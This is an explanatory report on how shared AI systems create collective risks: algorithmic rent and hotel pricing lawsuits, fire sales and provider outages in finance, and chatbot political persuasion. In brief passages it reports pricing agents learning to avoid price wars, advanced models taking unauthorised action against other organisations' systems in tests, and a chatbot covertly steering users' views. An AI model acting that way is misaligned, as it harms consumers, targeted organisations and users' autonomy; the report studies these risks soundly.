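RealPage reached a settlement with the federal government in November 2025, and Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported a judge's approval in May 2026. The main terms are:

| | Rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Data for recommendations | Only the landlord's own private data, plus public data | A building with under two years of records may borrow another owner's data from a different metropolitan area, if its own landlord has nothing comparable. Some survey data from before 30 September 2024 |
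| Data for training models | Private data at least 12 months old and not from current leases, with no rents | One model that predicts renewals may use the rents in renewal offers |
| Local models | New models may not distinguish areas within the country | Three existing models may distinguish states and regions |
| Floors and ceilings | Prices must be able to fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can exceed the ceiling, and the landlord sets that percentage | None |
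| Acceptance | Each landlord configures auto-accept for itself, and RealPage may not require or reward acceptance | None |

The judgment also requires RealPage to stop surveying landlords for private data and to stop discussing pricing strategies at its user meetings. A monitor will check compliance for three years, or up to four and a half if the government extends the term. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four. Officials can inspect the software's code, which could show whether it sets rents for landlords jointly.

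These terms should greatly reduce the use of pooled data, but they do less about common pricing rules. In its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the agreement would prevent RealPage from setting such rules, and how much data from competing landlords the company could still use. The concern is reasonable, because Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of joint pricing among users of LRO, which relied less on private data. RealPage denies wrongdoing, and one of its lawyers said the settlement endorsed the legality of its product changes.

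RealPage paid no federal penalty (Baker McKenzie, *United States DOJ Settles RealPage Case*, 2025), but renters brought class actions against it and about 50 landlords. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements totaling nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). That is roughly a quarter of the overcharge that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for a single year. Settlements also reflect the chance that the plaintiffs would have lost, so this comparison doesn't show what a court would have awarded.

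Some state claims continue. RealPage argued that its federal settlement made the states' antitrust claims moot, and the states urged the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. One landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for $7 million, and MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reported the court's approval in June. The District of Columbia is suing RealPage and several landlords in its own court, and the judge has cancelled the 29 March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

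### Las Vegas and Atlantic City

Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about the same hotel software. The software, Cendyn's GuestRev, recommends room prices at least once a day. Guests sued several casino-hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used it, and lost in the Ninth Circuit in August 2025 (*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*).

The Las Vegas hotels adopted the software at different times between 2004 and about 2014. Each gave Cendyn its private data on prices and occupancy. The guests alleged that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations, and that staff needed special permission to override one. The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. A lower court dismissed this claim for lack of supporting facts. On appeal, the guests dropped it and argued only that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn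 had raised prices "in the aggregate".

The judges saw these contracts as ordinary purchases. Hotels had to pay and Cendyn had to supply the software, but hotels could still set their own prices and buy other software. The judges compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells many hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start selling late check-outs, but they would still compete for guests. The court held that "antitrust law provides no mechanism" for adding up independent contracts when none restrains competition by itself. This leaves the same gap as use-based regulation, because a court that finds each contract harmless does not consider their combined effect.

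The comparison with market research is weaker for software that keeps reacting to competitors. GuestRev eventually included a tool that collected rivals' public prices. Unlike a report on guests' sleeping habits, such a tool can make rivals respond faster to a price cut, and a hotel gains little from a cut that its rivals match at once. The court may still have been right that these plaintiffs had not alleged enough.

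The ruling in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* is narrower than its result suggests. In footnotes, the judges wrote that their analysis might have been different if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, and that hotels could still be liable if they had agreed to follow optional recommendations. They left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026, according to Law360's *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*.

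In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar lawsuit against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. These guests did allege that the software combined each hotel's private data with its competitors' data, and that every hotel knew this and knew that the others knew it. As in the earlier case, the alleged acceptance rate was 90% and staff needed permission to override a price.

The guests also drew evidence from the economics of casinos. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. A casino-hotel acting alone has a strong reason to cut prices when its rooms are empty, because guests gamble. According to official reports cited by the court, casinos brought in more than half of the industry's revenue and rooms less than a fifth. The guests also quoted a former executive of the vendor who had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

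The lower court had wanted more detail about how the algorithm exchanged information. The appeals judges thought it unfair to expect guests to explain secret software before they had any right to examine it. The judges also rejected the argument that the hotels could not have conspired because they had signed up at different times over 14 years, because the guests' claim was about the hotels using the software at the same time. The opinion borrows a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If a man named Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from a whole market and tell everyone what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

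The judges had to assume the allegations were true, so nobody has yet established that Cendyn combined the hotels' data. It is also unclear whether the two rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, think they arguably do. But Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* points out that the Ninth Circuit never addressed the hub-and-spoke claim, because the Las Vegas guests had abandoned it. That was the claim that succeeded in Atlantic City, so the conflict may be smaller than the opposite results suggest.

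### The Yardi cases

Renters have brought similar claims against Yardi, another supplier of property software. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Washington state, let the case proceed in December 2024. He reasoned that Yardi had invited landlords to trade sensitive information for the ability to charge more, and that they had accepted by signing up. A&O Shearman's *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case* (2024) reports his view that collusion through an algorithm can count as classic price-fixing and fall under the per se rule. Earlier courts had applied the rule of reason at this stage, according to Foley & Lardner's *Federal Court Applies Antitrust Standard of Per Se Illegality*.

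In March 2026, Lasnik dismissed out-of-state landlords from the *Duffy* case because his court had no jurisdiction over them, but Yardi and landlords with ties to Washington remained defendants, Multifamily Dive reported. Yardi had also asked for judgment without a trial, and the renters opposed the request.

In a separate case, *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a California state court gave judgment for Yardi in 2025. The renters' side had been able to examine the source code by then, and the evidence showed that the software did not use one landlord's confidential data to set another's rents. A complaint about pooled data can therefore survive at first but fail once someone examines the code.

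| | Pooled private data | Control over prices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas hotels | Not alleged | 90% acceptance alleged, hotels could override | Dismissed |
| Atlantic City hotels | Alleged, with mutual knowledge | 90% acceptance alleged, hotels could override | Can proceed |
| *Duffy v. Yardi* | Alleged, with mutual knowledge | Landlords could depart from recommendations | Can proceed |
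| *Mach v. Yardi* | Evidence showed none | Not decisive | Yardi won |

The deciding fact was that firms pooled private data, each knowing that its competitors were contributing theirs. Delegation of pricing cannot explain the results, because it was nearly the same in the Las Vegas and Atlantic City cases. The Ninth Circuit held that hotels may independently choose a product their rivals already use, so knowing that competitors use the same software is not enough for liability either. Holland & Knight (2024) had already identified an emerging consensus among trial courts that a case can proceed if users knowingly contribute sensitive data to an algorithm that sets prices for all of them.

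Courts treat the pooling of competitors' confidential data as evidence of an agreement, because a firm has little reason to let rivals benefit from its data unless it expects something in return. Pooling is not automatically illegal, however. A vendor can avoid the inference of an agreement by keeping each customer's data separate, even if its pricing rules still push prices up.

### New laws in California and New York

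California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, changes the state's antitrust law for all industries. It prohibits anyone from using or distributing "a common pricing algorithm as part of a contract", combination or conspiracy to restrain trade. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the definition, which covers any method "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data, private or not, to recommend or influence a price. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) explains that legislators dropped an earlier draft's ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' private data.

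Since this part of the law still requires an agreement, it mostly prohibits what was already illegal. A second prohibition goes further because it doesn't require proof of a conspiracy. It applies to anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm and coerces another person to adopt its recommended price. It is unclear how much pressure counts as coercion. Cutting off customers who reject the recommended prices might count, but it's less clear whether making the prices tedious to override would.

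Plaintiffs in California no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, as Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains. This procedural change may be the biggest in practice, since more cases should reach the stage at which plaintiffs can examine the software. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

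New York's law applies only to housing, but it depends less on proof of an agreement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 15 December. It covers software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning it collects information such as rents or supply levels from two or more landlords, processes it with an algorithm, and recommends rents or other lease terms. Landlords who set rents on such recommendations "knowingly or with reckless disregard" count as colluding, so a plaintiff need not prove that they agreed with each other.

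RealPage sued New York in November 2025, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment because it bans even advice based on public information. It had challenged a similar ban in Berkeley, California, on the same grounds earlier that year. The argument tests how far legislatures can go beyond restricting the use of pooled private data. A state can defend a ban on exchanging business secrets more easily than a ban on analysing advertised rents, although such analysis may also keep prices high.

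### Article 101 and the Eturas judgment

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition. It also prohibits "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate without reaching an agreement, knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Firms may still adapt to what they see their competitors doing, so parallel conduct alone is lawful, as it is in the US.

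The leading case on shared software is *Eturas*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 21 January 2016. Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In August 2009 its administrator messaged the agencies through the system about a limit on discounts, and the software then capped online discounts at 3%. An agency could offer a bigger discount only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies.

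The Court held that an authority may presume that agencies which knew of the message took part in a concerted practice. An agency can rebut this presumption by showing that it publicly distanced itself from the cap, reported it to the authorities, or regularly gave larger discounts. But proof that the administrator sent the message does not by itself prove that an agency read it. National courts must also consider other evidence and give each agency a fair chance to show that it did not know of the message.

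No agency in *Eturas* had to contribute secret data. The shared cap, and the knowledge that competitors faced the same cap, took the place of the pooled data at issue in Atlantic City. The result resembles *Interstate Circuit*, but the EU judgment is clearer that a firm must act to escape liability, because its silence can be evidence against it once it knows of the cap. EU law can also reach a vendor that does not compete in the affected market. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped chemical producers run cartels.

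A modern pricing program may not send any messages that people can read. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors partly address this by warning that firms may collude if they feed sensitive information into a shared pricing tool. The guidelines do not object to software that uses only public data. European firms that buy the same program, but do not exchange sensitive information or know of a common restriction, are therefore in much the same position as the Las Vegas hotels.

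### Higher prices that remain lawful

A pricing vendor shared by competitors can raise their prices without breaking US federal or EU law. If its program always moves two firms' prices together and misreads their sales records, it can recommend a price of 100 to both without using either firm's data to set the other's price. The firms may have bought the program separately and not know about the error. New York might treat such software differently if it set rents, because the vendor would still be collecting information from two landlords.

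The law is clearer when competitors don't share a vendor. A hotel may use its own software to find the highest price its guests will pay. It may track competitors' published prices and match every cut within minutes, even if it knows that this discourages them from cutting. Two hotels may also give their pricing to separate AI agents that both learn to avoid price wars, as the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments did. As long as the hotels don't communicate or agree on anything, there is no conspiracy under the Sherman Act and no concerted practice under Article 101. California's new law doesn't cover separate algorithms, and New York's doesn't cover hotels. Guests would therefore have no antitrust claim even if the two hotels charged 100 instead of 66.7 for years.

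## Shared models and providers in the financial system

Financial firms can also act alike without any agreement, and the damage can go well beyond higher prices. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system stops serving the economy, for example because banks stop lending or payments stop arriving. AI could add to this risk if firms with similar models interpret the same news the same way and sell the same assets together, which lowers prices and forces other firms to sell too. It could also add to the risk if banks that use AI for different tasks depend on one provider and lose its service at the same moment.

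### How selling together forces further sales

Many investment funds buy assets partly with borrowed money, which is called leverage. Lenders usually require a fund's own money to stay above a certain share of its assets. If prices fall and the fund drops below that share, it has to sell assets to repay some of its debt, however bad the price. When many funds have to do this at once, economists call it a fire sale.

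Suppose ten hedge funds each hold $100 million of the same bond, bought with $89 million of debt and $11 million of their own money. Their lenders require each fund's own money to be at least 10% of its assets. Ten asset managers with no debt also hold the bond, and all ten use the same AI model to read the news. For simplicity, assume that every $100 million of sales lowers the bond's price by 1%. The model then misreads a central bank's statement, and each asset manager sells $20 million of the bond.

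| Sales | Price falls by | Each fund's assets after the fall | Each fund's own money | Each fund must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers sell $200 million | 2% | $98.0m | $9.0m | $8.0m |
| Funds sell $80 million | 0.8% | $89.3m | $8.3m | $6.5m |
| Funds sell $65 million | 0.65% | $82.3m | $7.7m | $4.8m |
| Funds sell $48 million | 0.48% | $77.1m | $7.4m | $3.4m |

After the first fall in price, a fund still owes $89 million, so the $2 million loss comes entirely out of its own money. The remaining $9 million can support only $90 million of assets, so the fund has to sell $8 million of the $98 million it holds. Later rounds of selling are smaller, and the price settles about 4.8% below where it started. By then each hedge fund has lost about 40% of its own money because of a mistake by a model that none of them used.

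If only one manager had used the model, its sale would have lowered the price by 0.2% and no fund would have had to sell, because the lenders' limit takes effect only after a fall of about 1.1%. Initial sales ten times as large therefore cause a fall about 24 times as large. A supervisor who checked any one manager would find an ordinary sale. The example leaves out investors who buy when prices drop, who would normally stop the fall earlier, so the danger is greatest when these investors have also lost money or rely on similar models.

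### Losing a provider together

The other route is a failure at a shared provider, which can disrupt many firms even when their decisions differ. One bank may use a foundation model to score loans, another may use the same model to screen payments for fraud, and an insurer may use it to sort claims. These firms may hold different assets and interpret news differently, but if the provider's servers fail, all three lose a tool at once. The bank that screens payments then has to release them unchecked or hold them back. If it holds them, companies waiting for the money may run short of cash and miss payments of their own.

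When banks use different models, they are less likely to misread the news in the same way, but an outage can still affect all of them if the models run on the same cloud service. A bank with good manual procedures can cope with an outage for an afternoon, but probably not for several days.

### Five features of AI and five older weaknesses

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a policy note by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), connects AI to five known sources of financial crises. It condenses their December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. The five sources are leverage; liquidity mismatch, where a firm promises to pay out cash on demand but holds assets that take time to sell; common exposures, where many firms face the same risk; interconnectedness, where firms have claims on each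 other in a network too complex to see clearly; and lack of substitutability, where a critical service has very few suppliers.

Cecchetti and colleagues give most weight to five features of AI:

| Feature | How it could make a crisis more likely or worse |
|---|---|
| Concentration | A few providers serve many firms, and high costs keep out new providers and make it hard to switch when one fails |
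| Model uniformity | Firms that use the same few models take similar positions and react alike to shocks, which adds to the effect of leverage |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Supervisors cannot see indirect links, such as those through clients of clients, and may discover only in a crisis that a service has no substitute |
| Excessive trust | Users follow a model's output blindly and use it for tasks it was not designed for, then abandon it abruptly when it errs |
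| Speed | Firms react to shocks faster, and people have less time to stop a process that has gone wrong |

They also point out that models learn from historical data and may badly underestimate events that rarely or never appear in it. If many firms' models underestimate the same danger, the firms will all discover it at the same time, and their investors may rush to withdraw their money before anything has gone wrong.

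This is a map of what could happen, based on economic reasoning and comparisons with earlier crises. It highlights the features connected to the most weaknesses, but a feature with one strong connection could matter more than a feature with four weak ones.

The proposals mostly adapt existing rules. Cecchetti and colleagues think the most urgent change is to recalibrate the capital banks hold against losses and the cash or easily sold assets they hold against withdrawals, because AI could make bank runs faster and cyberattacks more frequent. They also suggest wider use of circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading after a sharp price move. In the bond example, a halt after the first 2% fall would give the managers time to notice the misreading, though the hedge funds would still have to meet their lenders' demands. Central banks may need to lend faster and to more kinds of firms.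 Under another proposal, investment funds would carry a label if AI determined their strategy.

AI providers would also need to have something of their own to lose if their products cause harm, and the firms that use AI would have to show that they understand the risks. Both measures first require clear law on who is responsible when an AI system contributes to a loss. Supervisors need more staff and computing power, and ideally their own AI systems. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that supervisors will probably also rely on a few tools and trust them too much.

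The note says that recalibrating existing tools will probably keep the system resilient, but acknowledges that provider concentration and model uniformity may require changes beyond the current framework. The second view seems more convincing for outages, because extra capital helps a bank absorb a loss but does not restore its provider's servers.

### The European Central Bank and the Financial Stability Board

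On 18 November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) published a special feature on these risks, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), which draws on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the main figures. About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, roughly 6.5 percentage points more than a year earlier. American surveys show more AI use in finance, information technology and professional services than in manufacturing, although the surveys define AI use too differently to be compared directly. On Anthropic's Claude.ai, the share of task-oriented conversations in which people handed over the work instead of asking for help with it rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August.

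The feature's main finding on shared providers is that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. Weistroffer also developed an indicator of companies' exposure to opportunities and risks from AI. By this measure, a sizeable share of companies are exposed, mainly in information technology and finance. This matters to banks because a borrower whose business AI undermines may stop repaying its loans. But the indicator does not measure how many banks depend on the same model provider, which one would need to know to estimate the damage from an outage. The feature calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

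Leitner, Singh and colleagues wrote in the ECB's *The rise of artificial intelligence* (2024) that widespread adoption "may harbour the potential" for more herding and more closely correlated markets. They said the risk from suppliers depended on AI being widely used and its market being concentrated. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) treats "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" as already adding to operational risk. The ECB has therefore observed growing adoption and dependence on few suppliers, but it is still an inference that this dependence would spread or deepen a financial crisis, or that AI makes investors herd.

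The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks across borders, is more worried about attacks. Its chair is Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors published on 31 August 2026, he ranked the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk as the "most immediate concern" for the financial system (FSB, *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*, 2026). According to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, Bailey asked financial firms and their technology suppliers to plan for more serious events, in which several firms, or technology they share, are disrupted at the same time.

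An attacker who breaks into one widely used supplier can disrupt all its customers, as a fault there could, but can also choose a day when markets are already under strain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes Bailey's view that AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and undermine confidence across the system, especially because service providers are so concentrated. Martin notes that the letter followed tests at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute in which advanced models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. Those incidents are evidence that the models can attack, but it is Bailey's judgement that this could lead to a loss of confidence in the whole financial system.

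Bailey also raised the growing use of leverage in bond and share markets, according to a Financial Stability Board press release (2026). Combined with high valuations and optimism about AI, this leverage could deepen a fall in prices. That makes forced sales more dangerous, whether or not AI models start them.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), from the US Federal Reserve, reports the best-known test. It repeated a 2009 experiment in which Cipriani and Guarino had 32 finance professionals in London trade an asset, but put four language models in the traders' place. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and can buy, sell or do nothing. The price starts at 50 and moves after each trade.

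In one version of the experiment, the price takes full account of earlier trades, so traders always do best by following their own signals. For example, after one purchase the price rises to 70, because a purchase suggests a good signal. A trader with a bad signal should then value the asset at only 50, since the two signals cancel out, and should sell.

In the other version, there is probably no news under the rules, so the price moves slowly and is only about 58 after two purchases. But traders who receive a signal know that there is news, and even a trader with a bad signal should then value the asset at about 69. That trader can expect to profit by ignoring the signal and buying. Economists call this herding, and a run of such decisions is an information cascade.

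| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Full price adjustment: followed their own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Full price adjustment: made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Slow price adjustment: followed their own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Slow price adjustment: made the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

The language models herded less than people, and all of the 9% were trades against the crowd. This was partly because the models often did not take the other traders into account. In nearly two thirds of their decisions, they calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone. When prices adjusted slowly, herding would have been profitable in more than a third of cases, but the models never herded. When Hansen and Lee told them when herding was profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's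 currency. A trading firm would presumably give its software this kind of guidance.

A bigger problem with using the result to dismiss the worry about shared models is that Hansen and Lee define herding as imitation and explicitly leave model uniformity aside. The ten managers in the bond example sell together without imitating anyone, because the same model read the same statement. In the experiment, each trader had a separate signal, so traders who followed their signals often disagreed. If everybody had received the same signal, the language models' 97% would have meant that nearly all of them made the same trade, while the people would have been more divided. Haoyang Liu, who discussed the study at a Dallas Fed conference, observed that almost all the information available to AI is public. Hansen and Lee, who call their conclusions about financial stability speculative, suggest that AI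 might make investors' reactions more varied, but that seems to require investors' AI systems to have different information or reason differently.

In one variation of the experiment, Hansen and Lee changed the signals' colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad. One of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then bought on bad news and sold on good every time. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Better models may avoid this mistake, but the result shows how one model's quirk can lead every trader that uses it to make the same mistake at once.

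The type of AI also matters. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors who must decide whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. This is a standard case of liquidity mismatch, in which a fund that could pay everyone over time may fail if all its investors withdraw at once. One group of simulated investors used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, and all of them withdrew even when the fund was healthy. During training, staying occasionally brought a total loss, while withdrawing always brought a small, safe return. Each loss lowered the programs' score for staying, so they learned to withdraw and then had little chance to discover that staying had become safe.

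The language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund's health was middling, an investor should have stayed if the others stayed and left if they left. Identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about each other, so some stayed while others withdrew. Giving each model a slightly different private estimate of the fund's health brought their predictions closer together, and they then acted alike. So varied information does not necessarily produce varied behaviour, and knowing that investors share a model is not enough to predict whether they will run on a fund.

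Results from larger simulated markets also conflict. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models usually traded near an asset's fundamental value and seldom produced the bubbles and crashes that people do in the same experiments. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found behaviour so varied that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI agents were too ready to sell assets that had risen since they bought them, a well-known human habit. If many agents share that habit, they have a common reason to sell that is unrelated to news.

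### Evidence from live markets

A survey of research on trading agents, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), helps explain some of the disagreement. In one study it covers, agents with similar prompts traded alike. In another, models copied analysts' ratings when their instructions included them. Hansen and Lee's experiment had no analysts to copy. According to the survey, nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

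*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) follows agents from four model families in live markets and records what each one saw before it acted. It reports that set phrases emerged on the agents' shared boards. Agents that use similar wording may still trade differently, and the study treats whether they do as a separate question.

Researchers already have a suitable measure of how much human investors trade in the same direction. The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure takes the share of a stock's traders who are buying, compares it with the share across all stocks, and subtracts the difference expected by chance. It does not distinguish imitation from a shared model or shared news, but that hardly matters for forced sales, because the price falls just as far whatever made the firms sell together. None of the studies in the survey has applied the measure to live trading by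 AI agents.

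## Small influences on opinion and expression across millions of users

Shared models can also influence what people think and write. If a chatbot describes one side of a political question slightly more favourably than the other, this is normally lawful and will change very few users' minds. But if the chatbot answers millions of people before a close vote, those few could decide the result.

### How a slight lean could decide a referendum

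Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, and without any chatbot, No would win by 5,010,000 votes to 4,990,000. Four million of the voters use the same chatbot, which leans slightly towards Yes. If this lean raises each user's chance of voting Yes by 0.3 percentage points, 12,000 people switch sides and Yes wins by 4,000 votes. The average shift across all voters is only 0.12 points, and about 332 of every 333 users vote as they would have anyway.

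The lean matters because it is the same for everyone. If each of the four million users had a different adviser, each with a lean of 3 points in a random direction, the leans would almost cancel out and typically change the total by about 60 votes. A shared lean of 0.3 points would change it by about 12,000.

The example assumes that the effect lasts until polling day, that all the users' chatbots lean the same way, and that no other source counteracts them. Yes needs more than 10,000 people to switch, so relaxing any one of these assumptions can restore the original result:

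| Change to the example | Net votes switched to Yes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | Yes |
| Only 40% of the effect lasts | 4,800 | No |
| A quarter of users have a chatbot that leans equally far towards No | 6,000 | No |
| Other sources cancel half the effect | 6,000 | No |
| All three | 1,200 | No |

### What one conversation can do

Chatbots can be persuasive when researchers tell them to be. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. Each model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the leading models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of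 GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than a point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence helped more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, so a routine update could change a chatbot's influence on all its users at once.

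Opinions of well-known candidates seem harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model supported rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that effect remained after a month. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the same team found shifts of around ten points in Canada and Poland, and of 10 to 14 points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

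These are large effects compared with political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai say moves vote choices by less than one percentage point. But a shift of a few points on a rating scale does not imply an equal shift in votes. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the American shifts were seldom large enough to change how people planned to vote. The models were also being used to persuade, and an unintended lean would probably have a smaller effect.

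### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Outside experiments, people rarely use a chatbot in order to have their minds changed. To get closer to normal use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

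| | Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

(A standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary between people.)

Participants rarely encountered the hidden persuasion. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants in that group never saw it mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had added features to encourage talk about the economy. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings to raise the topic encountered more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

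Timing probably explains part of the tenfold difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Hidden persuasion had a larger effect, 0.099 standard deviations, among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey. But in a side experiment on attitudes to social media, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks.

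The result weakens the fear that a company could secretly swing its users but does not rule out the referendum example. A shift of 1 point among four million users would be 40,000 votes. The uncertainty is much larger than the estimate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 in the intended one. An equally precise design would need about 400,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 points. Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

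A company that pushed harder would risk discovery. Participants in the hidden-persuasion group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot was less able to change people's minds about economic misconceptions when they had been warned of its political bias. An accidental lean may be harder to notice because nobody is trying to make it effective.

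### How often voters ask

About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Political questions are a small part of this use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week. About 5.75% touched on politics or social issues and 0.51% on elections or voting, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

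But people ask chatbots about elections more often when they are about to vote. On Election Day in November 2026, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters hear little about these contests from other sources, and the Massachusetts experiment suggests that opinions on such measures are easier to move. A lean in a chatbot's answers is therefore more likely to decide a local ballot measure than a presidential election. These figures cover only one company's chatbot, whose users may differ from other voters.

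### Other sources and older media

Most voters also hear from friends, newspapers and campaigns, and some will use several chatbots. Rival chatbots may not balance each other as rival newspapers can, because most larger models lean slightly to the left on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026). Patterns like this underlie the worry about "ideological homogenisation", which Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) mention among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. But a lean in a model's answers doesn't necessarily persuade anyone. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which would push left-wing and right-wing users further apart instead of moving everyone in one direction.

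Television and search engines also expose millions of people to the same material, so a chatbot's effect depends on what its users would otherwise have consulted. Somebody who gives up a fiercely partisan channel for a slightly slanted chatbot may end up better informed. Search engines usually link to several sources, whereas a chatbot tends to combine them into one answer. Chatbot conversations are also private, while anybody can watch a television channel and complain about its bias. Outsiders can still check a chatbot for bias by regularly asking it the same questions, as Velez and colleagues suggest.

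### Similar answers from different models

Even chatbots with no political lean can narrow the range of what people write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 requests with many possible good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning practically the same. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

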